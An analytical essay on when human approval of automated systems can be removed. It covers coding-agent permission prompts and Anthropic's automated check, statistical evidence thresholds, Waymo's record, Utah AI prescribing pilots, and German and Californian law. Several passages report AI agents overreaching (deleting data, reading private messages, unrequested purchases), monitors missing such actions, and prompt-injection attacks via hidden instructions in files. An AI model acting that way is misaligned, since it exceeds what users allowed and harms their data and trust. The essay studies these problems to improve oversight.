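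The users may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and people who switched it on may have worked on other kinds of projects or given clearer instructions. If they instead chose it for longer and riskier tasks, auto mode is better than the figures suggest. Anthropic could settle part of this by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and how many it flagged. For now, the comparison only weakly supports the experiment's result, but it does show that manual approval let some serious, unrequested harm through.

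### What other researchers found

People did much better in the closest independent test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

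Several differences could explain why this is so far above 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, and more than a third of those were overreach, so bad requests were common. Yan's measure also differs because an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but they blocked about 68% of the other overreaching actions. People can evidently judge an agent's actions when the requests are few and easy to understand.

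A second group in Yan's study had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. The reviewer referred all seven overreach actions and three that the task required. The participants had the last word, and they approved 46% of the overreach. If the reviewer had been able to refuse actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, but it might also have stopped the three necessary ones. However, the requests did not include a warning that the action went beyond the participant's instructions, and a warning might have changed some answers.

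Studies of programmers support Anthropic's claim that many approvals are careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may check the code because they see it as the product and leave the commands to the agent, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than the others. Knowing the risk was not enough to make them careful, though the difference between the groups may exist because they use agents more.

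People describe their own habits more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. An agent had asked one interviewee for permission to delete the computer's C drive. That interviewee would rather carry out any justified deletion by hand. So the check does catch some extreme cases, at least when the user is cautious.

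The 76.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the testers' approval of 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Probably people overestimate their own care, and the testers also took less care than they would have at work. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some evidence for overestimation. They had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes failed visibly. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks while remaining highly confident. Some ran checks that could not have revealed the problem.

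That finding also matters for the alternative to permission prompts, which is to let the agent finish and then review its work. A reviewer who relies on failed tests or error messages will miss a mistake that produces neither. Reviewing at the end removes the interruptions, but it doesn't by itself make the human better at noticing mistakes.

### Could a better check work?

Defenders of human approval can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that companies should repair the check before removing it. Their best evidence is that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

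A rejection rate doesn't measure what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, though. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer concerned only with danger would reject 0.1% of requests, far below the actual 3%. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers were careless; the evidence for that came from the planted commands. Nor does the 39% rejection rate for plans prove that people find dangerous steps in them, since they may be rejecting poor designs, which is also useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that human oversight lets users bring in their own context, preferences and expertise, which an automated check for danger would not supply.

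Another option is to have the person review only the commands that the automated check flags, which addresses both the rarity of dangerous commands and the reviewer's fatigue. Suppose 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous. If the check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones, roughly as in Anthropic's separate tests, it will flag 89 dangerous commands and about 400 harmless ones. The reviewer will then read about 489 commands instead of 100,000, and nearly one in five will be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. But the reviewer won't see the 11 dangerous commands that the check missed, and Yan's results show that the reviewer may approve many of the 89 it caught. The reviewer would need to see why the check flagged a command, and perhaps type a reason for overruling it.

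Companies could also test their reviewers continually. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses "canaries", test items planted to check whether an overseer is still paying attention. An overseer who misses one can be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment used this kind of item, a harmless prompt with dangerous text. A company that occasionally planted one in ordinary work would learn which of its programmers read the prompts, and could leave manual approval in place for them. The tests would also give programmers a reason to keep reading the prompts. Some would resent being tested, and a person working alone has no supervisor to act on the result.

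Redesigning the check can also make it less protective. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually, yet they felt no less in control. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

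Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. The developers wanted changes to both the check and the agent, and more than half of their responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A user who can undo a deletion doesn't have to recognise every bad one in advance. Uber took a similar approach after the Tempe crash, changing its software so that it could brake hard even when the driver failed to react.

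The 13.6% figure measures only the permission prompt that Anthropic chose to replace. Anthropic has not reported a test comparing auto mode with a well-designed human check. It could run one by repeating its study with programmers working on their own projects, and either hiding a dangerous step in a plan or showing them a short list of flagged commands with the reasons for each flag.

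## How much evidence should it take to remove the human?

A person who catches few mistakes may still be the only check a machine has. Before removing that person, a company needs to know how often the machine would cause harm without them. If failures are rare, measuring that rate takes a very large number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a coding agent gets a fraction F of its deletions wrong, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of n correct deletions in a row is (1 − F)^n. A long run without mistakes is unlikely if F is large, so such a run is evidence that F is small.

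To find out how small, look for the value of F at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is very close to −F, so nF ≈ 3 and F ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a run with no failures would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance. For 100 clean deletions, this approximation gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%.

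The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with 100 clean deletions may be nearly perfect, but 100 deletions are too few to rule out a failure rate of 3%. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

| Claim | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 300 | 470 |
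| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |

### Miles without a death

The last row comes from driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance.

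That only shows that the cars are no worse than people. To have an 80% chance of showing that they are 20% better, if they really are, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than people on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving alone before releasing them, at least for deaths.

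Waymo's fleet has since grown and now drives about four million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in roughly 16 months. The 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years, but a larger improvement needs fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's cars had a fifth of the human death rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they were safer than human drivers. Waymo would pass that total around the end of 2027 at its present pace, but it can collect this evidence only because it removed the drivers first.

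### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
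| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures imply about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had just over 1,000. The human rate includes an upward adjustment for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

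*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a similar pattern in older data. The researchers reviewed each crash report and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

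Waymo's cars had remote assistance available for all of their miles, and Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. The record is good evidence for removing the driver, but it doesn't show what would happen without the remote assistants.

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 for human drivers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that assistants had prevented one such crash every 20 million miles. Without them there would have been about 17, more than five times as many as happened but still far fewer than for human drivers. Waymo's cars would compare well with human drivers in either case, so that comparison can't show how much the assistants contributed. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the assistants' answers changed what the car did, which Waymo has not disclosed.

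### Evidence besides mileage

Because miles alone cannot show in advance whether a system is safe enough to drive without a human, developers combine them with other evidence, usually in a safety case. Waymo starts with the claim that driving without a human poses no unreasonable risk. It then divides the possible hazards into groups, sets criteria for each, and tests whether the system meets them. Every new software version must meet these criteria before release. Crash statistics collected afterward are a check on whether this process works.

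A developer that writes its own safety case also chooses the criteria. A partner can still be unconvinced by a good argument, as PACCAR was when it asked for an observer in Aurora's trucks. Waymo says independent analysts examine whether its process is appropriate.

Simulation can test events too rare to measure on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths caused by human error, but much weaker evidence about crashes that only software would cause, since those aren't in the historical records.

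Testing in stages produces another kind of evidence. While a safety driver is still in the car, engineers can study each intervention and work out what the car would have done without it. The driver therefore helps them measure the car's safety as well as prevent crashes. Permission prompts could provide similar evidence about software agents, because each one records an action the agent proposed and whether a person approved it. However, a person's approval is weak evidence that an action is safe, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

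The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen. Waymo's published figures compare its cars with all drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In development, Waymo also uses a stricter standard, a sober driver who is watching the hazard. It can't publish a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The case for auto mode similarly depends on whether it is compared with the typical user, who approves almost everything, or with a careful one.

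Demanding more evidence has a downside too. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released early may improve faster and save more lives overall, though a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry. For driverless cars, this is a serious argument against waiting for certainty, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. It is weaker for an agent that sorts files, where a few months' delay mostly wastes time.

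### Updates, rare events and missing miles

No single version of Waymo's software drove all those miles, which is an obvious objection to its record. Waymo pools its releases because, it says, dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the statistics less reliable. It also says that most of the miles are recent. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million through March, so the cars drove nearly a fifth of their miles in the following three months.

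How much an update weakens the evidence from Waymo's past safety record depends on the kind of crash. At Waymo's average rate, its cars have about 34 crashes with injuries every 50 million miles, so if a new version doubled that rate, Waymo would probably notice within a few months. Crashes with serious injuries are much rarer, at about one every 100 million miles. A version that tripled that rate would add only about one crash in three months, which nobody could tell from bad luck, so Waymo has to rely on tests before release to catch an increase in the worst crashes.

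Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national death rate that includes freeways and rural roads.

IIHS thinks the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and a crash rate can't be calculated without both. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and about a quarter of the incidents before they could compare anything.

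Even the institute's study relied on Waymo for the mileage. A company that removes its human backup can therefore decide how much the public learns about the results, and a company with a poor record has the least reason to publish.

### Fifty-two actions

The public evidence for software agents is much thinner. The best test of Anthropic's automated check on real mistakes is still the one from March 2026, in which the check missed about nine of 52 overreaching actions (17%).

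A 95% interval includes every true rate that could reasonably have produced nine misses. If the check really misses 9.4% of such actions, it would miss 4.9 out of 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so nine is just under two standard deviations above the average. If it misses 29.7%, the average would be 15.4, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so nine is just under two standard deviations below. Rates outside this range fit the result badly, so the interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

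The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used these cases while designing the check, for example to decide how cautious its first stage should be and what information it should receive. A system usually does somewhat better on cases used to tune it than on new ones.

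A second test used 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders. The check missed 5.7% of them, with a much narrower interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. Anthropic could generate as many of these cases as it liked, but it had to wait for an agent to do something dangerous in a real session. A narrow interval on artificial cases may still be less useful than a wide one on real cases if real agents misbehave in ways the test's designers didn't imagine.

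Besides the miss rate, a user needs to know how often the agent attempts something unauthorised. If it does so once in 1,000 actions and the check misses 17% of those attempts, about one action in 5,900 will be unauthorised and get past the check. Across the interval for the miss rate, that figure ranges from about one in 10,600 to one in 3,400. If the agent makes such an attempt once in 100 actions, all of these rates are ten times higher. An outsider would need good measurements of both the agent and its check to certify the arrangement.

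### A doctor's approval in Utah

Utah is removing human approval from an AI in planned stages. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to offer acne prescriptions written by an AI, which can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A doctor reviews the AI's work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The rule of three gives the most that a perfect record could establish by the end of each stage.

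| Stage | The doctor's role | What a faultless record shows |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Error rate below about 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every decision afterwards | Error rate below about 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

An AI that prescribed wrongly for one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without a mistake. One that prescribed wrongly for one in 200 would have about an 8% chance of getting through all 500 patients without a mistake. The pilot should therefore catch a system that makes frequent errors, but a clean result would not show whether the AI harms one patient in a thousand.

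The calculation also assumes that the doctor notices every error. If the doctor notices only half, 500 clean reviews show an error rate below 1.2%, twice the figure in the table. A doctor who has just approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row is much like a programmer answering permission prompts. Planting errors, and stopping them before they reach a patient, would show what share the doctor catches.

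For acne creams, a 0.6% error rate may be acceptable. Most mistakes will presumably mean irritated skin or spots that don't clear up, and the patient can stop using the cream. Limiting what the AI may prescribe probably improves safety as much as the 500 reviews do.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, covers medicines for which errors could be more serious. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by Dinsmore, reports that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which reviewers sample about 10% at random. If the doctor finds no errors in those 250, that shows an error rate below 1.2% for the class. Counting each class separately is a sensible precaution, but it slows the collection of evidence. To show an error rate below 0.1%, reviewers would have to check another 2,750 renewals in the class without finding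 an error. At a 10% sampling rate, the AI would have to process 27,500 more renewals to supply that many checks.

Bressman (2026) criticizes the refill pilot in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calling the state's approach a flawed playbook. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about the pilot in April and warned against letting AI or financial motives override its duties. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied by describing each agreement of this kind as a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules.

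As a test, the acne pilot has some features that driverless cars lack. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, so Nolla's permission lapses unless the state extends it. Nolla has reporting duties, and it may share patient data with the state or with state-vetted auditors to check its statistics. It cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar for cars in 2016, with pilots that produce evidence, scheduled reviews of that evidence, and rules that change as a result.

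### Why agents are harder to certify

The rule of three assumes that the trials are comparable and independent, and that they resemble the conditions in which people will later use the machine. Driving meets these assumptions fairly well, but the work agents do often doesn't.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to count an AI agent's failures. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in 10,000 actions and takes 200 actions in a typical session. Its failure rate is 0.01% per action but about 2% per session, and a developer could truthfully advertise either. Driving statistics have the same problem on a smaller scale. Waymo notes that the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the national count of crashes therefore makes the fleet look much worse than it is. Road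 safety researchers have worked out conventions for handling this.

An agent's tasks also vary more than a car's. Ten thousand file edits without an error are poor evidence that an agent will send a payment correctly. A developer could keep a separate record for each kind of action, as Utah does for each class of drugs, but the rare and dangerous kinds would have the fewest recorded cases.

The system keeps changing. A new model may replace the agent, the automated check or both, while administrators edit the rules and users connect new tools. Waymo at least controls every part of its car and can test a complete version before release, whereas the developer of a coding agent doesn't know which tools its customers will connect.

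Attackers pose a different problem because they look for the cases that testing missed. Liu and colleagues mention an attack from March 2025 in which hidden characters in a configuration file could manipulate what the coding tools Copilot and Cursor produced. An agent might handle a million ordinary files correctly and still fail every time it opens the altered one. The chance of failure then depends on how many people use the attack, which can't be estimated from how the agent handles ordinary files.

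Finally, copies of the same agent tend to fail together. Normally, 3,000 deletions without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. But if they came from 30 projects with 100 deletions each, deletions in the same project would resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 deletions count as about 275 and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

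In Anthropic's comparison with Codex on hidden instructions, all 720 attacks on each Claude model failed, which would put the success rate below about 0.4% if every attack were an independent test. But the attacks came from only 72 scenarios. If a model responds to the same scenario in nearly the same way every time, the number of independent tests is closer to 72, and the upper limit on the success rate is closer to 4%.

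Correlated failures are also worse when they happen. A developer has time to notice and correct a fault that ruins one project a day, but a fault that appears in every copy on the same morning may do all its damage before anyone reacts.

### Why agents are easier to test

Anthropic's check is easier to retest than a self-driving car. Engineers can save the messages and actions that the check reads and replay them through a new version. The 10,000 real actions that Anthropic used in March would be enough to test every later version. Waymo can replay what its sensors recorded, but when the new software steers differently, Waymo has to simulate the other road users.

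Replay works less well for the agent itself. Once a new model chooses a different command, the saved results no longer apply, and it needs a working environment to act in, such as a sandbox. Engineers can give the agent a copy of a company's database, let it delete anything, and restore the copy before the next trial. Because a failure that would be disastrous in real use does almost no harm there, they can repeat the test thousands of times to measure how often the agent fails. They can't do that with a robotaxi and real pedestrians.

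Tests of agents can also be repeated often enough to make the rule of three useful. A developer could plausibly run 30,000 deletions in a sandbox before each release, varying the files, the instructions and the traps. For cars, Kalra and Paddock calculated that enough test driving would take decades. Developers of agents can usually run enough trials, but it is hard to make the trials realistic and varied enough, and to keep some of them hidden from the people who tune the system.

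### Certificates and risk tiers

Researchers have proposed ways to certify agents, and they differ from existing arrangements in what they ask for and who decides.

| Arrangement | What the developer or user has to show | Who judges | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety case | That driving without a human poses no unreasonable risk | Waymo, with independent analysis of its process | A new software version |
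| Utah's agreement | That the company follows its approved safety protocol | The state, with outside auditors if needed | The end of the 12 months |
| Autonomy certificate | That the agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher | An outside body | New tools or a new environment |
| TrustX ARC | How the agent scores on 12 kinds of risk | The organisation that built it, with outside validation in the top tier | New abilities, tools or setting |

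Feng and colleagues propose the autonomy certificate. They want evaluators to test an agent with a user available, since current benchmarks mostly measure how well it finishes tasks alone. Such a test would show whether an agent stops to consult someone when it should, but not how often it is wrong when it carries on. A certificate would therefore need to be accompanied by that error rate before anyone could use it to justify removing a person. In their scheme, an agent's "user" can also be another AI, so a certificate at the approver's level would not guarantee that a human approves anything.

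ARC, the risk scheme by Liu and colleagues, scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve factors, including how much it can access, how far damage could spread and whether its actions can be undone. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so a company can't use low scores on the other factors to hide a serious risk. The recommended controls for that tier include validation by a third party.

The rule is less helpful for deciding about approval steps. A coding agent that can permanently erase a database belongs in the top tier whether or not a person approves each deletion, so removing the approval would not change its rating. An agent that only sorts public documents and scores 1 on everything would move from the bottom tier to the top if its owner ended real-time oversight. ARC does call for a new assessment when the agent changes, which would partly address the problem of updates.

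### How many trials for one approval step?

Neither proposal sets a number of trials. For an approval step that mainly costs time, a rough number comes from comparing the cost of the prompt with the losses it prevents. Suppose a prompt takes 20 seconds of a programmer's time at $90 an hour, which is 50 cents, and a bad deletion costs $10,000. The prompt is worth keeping as long as

(chance that the deletion is bad) × (chance that the person stops it) × $10,000 > $0.50

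Here, the chance of a bad deletion means the chance that one gets past every other check. The evidence needed to drop the approval prompt then depends on how good the person is at catching these deletions.

| Share of bad deletions the person stops | Prompt stops being worthwhile below | Clean trials needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
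| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 1 in 2,700 | About 8,200 |

As companies argue, removing a human check requires less evidence when the check works poorly. But the company also designs the check, so if it builds a prompt that people click through, it needs less evidence to drop the prompt. A fairer standard would be based on the share of harmful actions that people stop when they have the best check the company could reasonably offer, such as a short list of flagged commands with the reason for each flag.

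The cost of a mistake matters even more. If a bad deletion cost $1 million, a company with careful reviewers would need six million clean trials, and keeping the prompt would probably be cheaper. The company would need only 600 trials if a data backup cut the loss to $100.

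## When do laws that require a human let the requirement end?

A software company can drop a permission prompt as soon as the prompt's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, but a legislature has to decide in advance who may remove the human and on what grounds. Some laws keep the requirement until a new law ends it. Others let companies remove the human in stages or after proving that the machine meets certain conditions, and a few let an official require the human again.

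### An approval step in German law

Germany's road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has included rules for driverless vehicles since 2021. A vehicle may drive in an approved area with nobody at the wheel if it has a *technical supervisor*. This must be a human being, not a company, who can deactivate the automation and approve manoeuvres.

If a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way round it is across a solid white line, a human driver might check for oncoming traffic and cross. The act requires a driverless vehicle to stop and involve the supervisor when it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

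| Stage | The vehicle | The technical supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights | Contacts any passengers immediately |
| Proposal | Suggests possible manoeuvres and sends data about the situation | Finds out why the vehicle stopped, and whether the data are good enough to judge by |
| Release | Waits | Approves the manoeuvre if it would not endanger traffic |
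| Manoeuvre | Drives round the van by itself | Does not steer |

German law requires a vehicle to request approval whenever it would have to break a rule, however confident its software is, whereas Waymo's cars request help mainly when their software is unsure. In other situations that the vehicle cannot handle, a separate clause lets the supervisor specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle must check and refuse if it would endanger anyone. Either the human or the vehicle can therefore stop a dangerous manoeuvre, as in the strictest combination of tester and auto mode in Anthropic's experiment.

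The supervisor does not do a safety driver's job. According to slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch constantly, because the vehicle must alert them. If the vehicle loses its radio connection to the supervisor, it must make a safe stop.

The ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) sets the supervisor's qualifications. A supervisor needs a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence and a fairly clean driving record. Supervisors may delegate work to people with three years' experience in the vehicle or transport sector. These people must train at least once a year and pass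 a practical test with simulated breakdowns.

German law also requires the records that American companies refused to give Senator Markey. The vehicle's registered keeper, usually the operator, must store the number and times of all approved manoeuvres and every command sent to the vehicle from outside. Authorities can demand this data when they need it to monitor safety. They could then see how often vehicles request approval, though a count of approvals alone would not show how often a supervisor refused.

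According to the German parliament's research service (*Autonomes Fahren*, 2026), a supervisor who negligently breaches their duties is liable under ordinary tort law. The vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault, so a victim does not have to prove that the supervisor made a mistake. The keeper must also buy liability insurance for the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021). These rules avoid much of Koopman's worry about remote assistants, since giving the human a different title would not leave the victim with only a product liability claim.

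### What would end the German requirement?

Even a perfect safety record would not end the requirement, because the act sets no number of miles or years after which a vehicle may operate without a supervisor. The authority must revoke the approval of an operating area if it learns that a human can no longer deactivate the vehicles or approve their manoeuvres there. An appeal does not delay the revocation.

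The 2021 law does not set out a later stage without a supervisor, although the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021) described it as the fourth of five stages towards fully automated driving. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, planned to begin regular driverless operation "initially" in defined areas, so "initially" referred to where the vehicles could drive.

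The ministry had to evaluate the law after 2023 and may do so again by 2030. These evaluations give parliament an occasion to reconsider the supervisor, but the requirement continues if parliament does nothing. In Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, the company's permission lapses unless the state renews it.

A human was required partly for legal reasons. The ministry's slides link the new role to a United Nations document on automated vehicles, especially its provisions on deactivation. Better driving software alone would not remove those legal reasons.

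In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom proposes relaxing the requirement for a technical supervisor. A company could serve as the supervisor, with employees sharing the work. Bitkom also wants lower formal qualifications and assurance that a brief loss of connection would not count as a failure to keep the supervisor available. Humans would still approve manoeuvres, but a company could use cheaper staff and divide their duties more freely.

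Germany requires a supervisor to be on site and watch constantly during testing, but in regular operation the supervisor may leave the vehicle and wait elsewhere for a request. Bitkom objects that companies cannot learn how passengers behave without a supervisor while one is sitting in the vehicle. It proposes allowing driverless tests first for vehicles that already have an operating permit, and later for a limited group of users under a testing permit.

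Germany's remote approval step has had little use outside trials so far. By May 2026 no company had moved a Level 4 pilot project into regular operation, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, although the authorities had approved about 250 test vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 functions. The studies and industry statements it reviewed mostly attributed this to the lack of common international rules, but some companies also considered the supervisor's duties or required qualifications excessive. There is therefore almost no evidence of how well this carefully designed step works at scale.

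After a safe stop, the supervisor must investigate the cause and document the result before letting the vehicle continue. This duty could become a problem in a large fleet. If a power cut forced hundreds of vehicles into safe stops at once, the investigations could create a longer queue than Waymo's confirmation requests did. The ordinance makes an exception for a stopped vehicle that endangers traffic. The operator must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

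### California's permits, and a step back

California lets companies remove the driver from self-driving cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first issues a permit to test with a driver, then one to test without a driver, and finally one for deployment, which allows public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

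Remote staff are still required at the last stage. The DMV's 2018 regulations, which created the driverless permits, required a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has also required companies to staff a telephone line for emergency services and to let emergency workers beside a vehicle speak to a remote human. The law addresses the problem San Francisco's dispatchers had during the December 2025 power cut. Bitkom recommends California's rules on emergency services as a model for Germany.

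A company can also lose a stage it has already reached. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver.

The DMV used the same power more narrowly against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order changed Waymo's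 deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets with nobody at the wheel, and it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat. The state had in effect required a human again on freeways. Waymo then went beyond the order and paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had allowed them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

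Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Its strong crash record could not resolve the DMV's concern, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The DMV restricted only freeway driving, which kept the benefits of driverless cars on other roads, where the evidence for them was strong.

Deciding when to lift the ban is harder. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo also paused its freeway rides, filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and resumed later in the year, but the correction was evidently not good enough.

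A numerical standard would help. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 3,000 mistake-free encounters with freeway work zones to show that its cars enter them wrongly less than once per 1,000 encounters. Its specialists could collect some of these on the road, and simulation could supply more. The encounters would have to include varied layouts of cones, signs and closed lanes.

### A driver in the cab

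California's legislature has twice passed bills to require a trained human in autonomous trucks. AB 316, passed in 2023, would have required a safety operator to be physically present in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the DMV already had the authority to regulate these vehicles. At the time, the DMV's rules did not allow autonomous trucks of that weight on public roads, so the vetoes did not immediately allow trucks to operate there without a human on board.

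AB 316 would have kept a safety operator in the trucks while the DMV prepared a report on their safety and their effect on jobs. The report would have been due in 2029 or after five years of testing, whichever came later. Lawmakers could then have used it to decide whether to keep the operator requirement.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, supported the bills on grounds of safety and employment. Trucks can do more damage than cars, and a person on board can act when the automation fails. Companies answered that the bills would block a technology that could prevent crashes caused by tired or distracted drivers. They also argued that a specialist agency should decide when a truck is ready.

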